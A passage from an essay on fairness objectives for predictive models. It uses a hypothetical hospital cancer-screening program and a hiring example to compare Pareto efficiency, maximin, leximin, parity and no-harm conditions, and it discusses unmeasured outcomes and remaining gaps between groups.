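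A deeper problem is that Pareto efficiency rules out very little. The models in the last row of the table, trained for one sex alone, are also Pareto-efficient, and they even had lower unfairness than maximin. In the hospital, A dominates D, but it doesn't dominate a program that finds 70.1 cancers on average in each group. The optimizer would choose that program over A, accepting almost 20 more missed cancers in the higher group to find a tenth of a cancer more in the lower group. Leximin has the same fault, whereas the sum of square roots would favor A over any equal result below 79.7. Developers could combine the two approaches by limiting how much one group may lose for each unit that the other gains.

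Wilms and Heitz use "Pareto-optimal" for rules that offer the best combinations of benefit to the decision-maker and a fairness score, rather than of the groups' results. If the hospital's benefit is the total number of cancers found and its fairness score is the gap, B, C and D are all Pareto-optimal in this sense. D qualifies because no option with a gap of zero has a larger total. Developers who see the term in a report need to check what it compares.

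### Unmeasured outcomes and remaining gaps

Under every objective in the first table, a program that flagged every patient would beat B. It would find all 100 cancers in each group, leaving no gap, but it would be useless. The menu lists only the cancers found, and these objectives protect only outcomes that someone has measured. The hospital could add a floor for the share of healthy patients the program correctly clears, but Mittelstadt and colleagues note that it may not be possible to raise both rates together. A no-harm condition that covered false alarms might rule out B if finding ten more cancers in the lower group meant more false alarms there.

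Group averages leave out what happens to individuals. Wilms and Heitz studied scores based on maximin, priority and minimum levels as well as parity. In their medical simulation, the best rules under parity treated the wrong patients to lower the better-off group's average benefit. Maximin removes this one incentive, because lowering that average never improves a maximin score. But their theorem still allows the best rule for a group to select the members with the lowest chances of success and reject those with the highest, if that reaches a given average benefit with the least loss of utility.

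Measuring the wrong outcome can also hide a loss to the worse-off group. Suppose two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs, and a hiring program becomes much better at recognizing strong candidates in one group and slightly better in the other. Recognition rates rise for both, which satisfies a no-harm condition on those rates. But strong candidates in the second group may get fewer jobs, because more people now rank above them. An objective based on jobs would count this as a loss.

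Even when developers measure the right outcome, large gaps can remain. If the hospital could choose the program that finds 99 and 81 cancers, it would choose it over B under six of the seven objectives, although the gap would grow from 10 to 18. It would keep B only under the no-harm condition combined with a parity objective. A moderate egalitarian would accept the new program but still count the wider gap as a drawback, which the other six objectives don't record. A strong egalitarian who gave each point of gap more than 1.25 times the weight of a cancer found would choose B.
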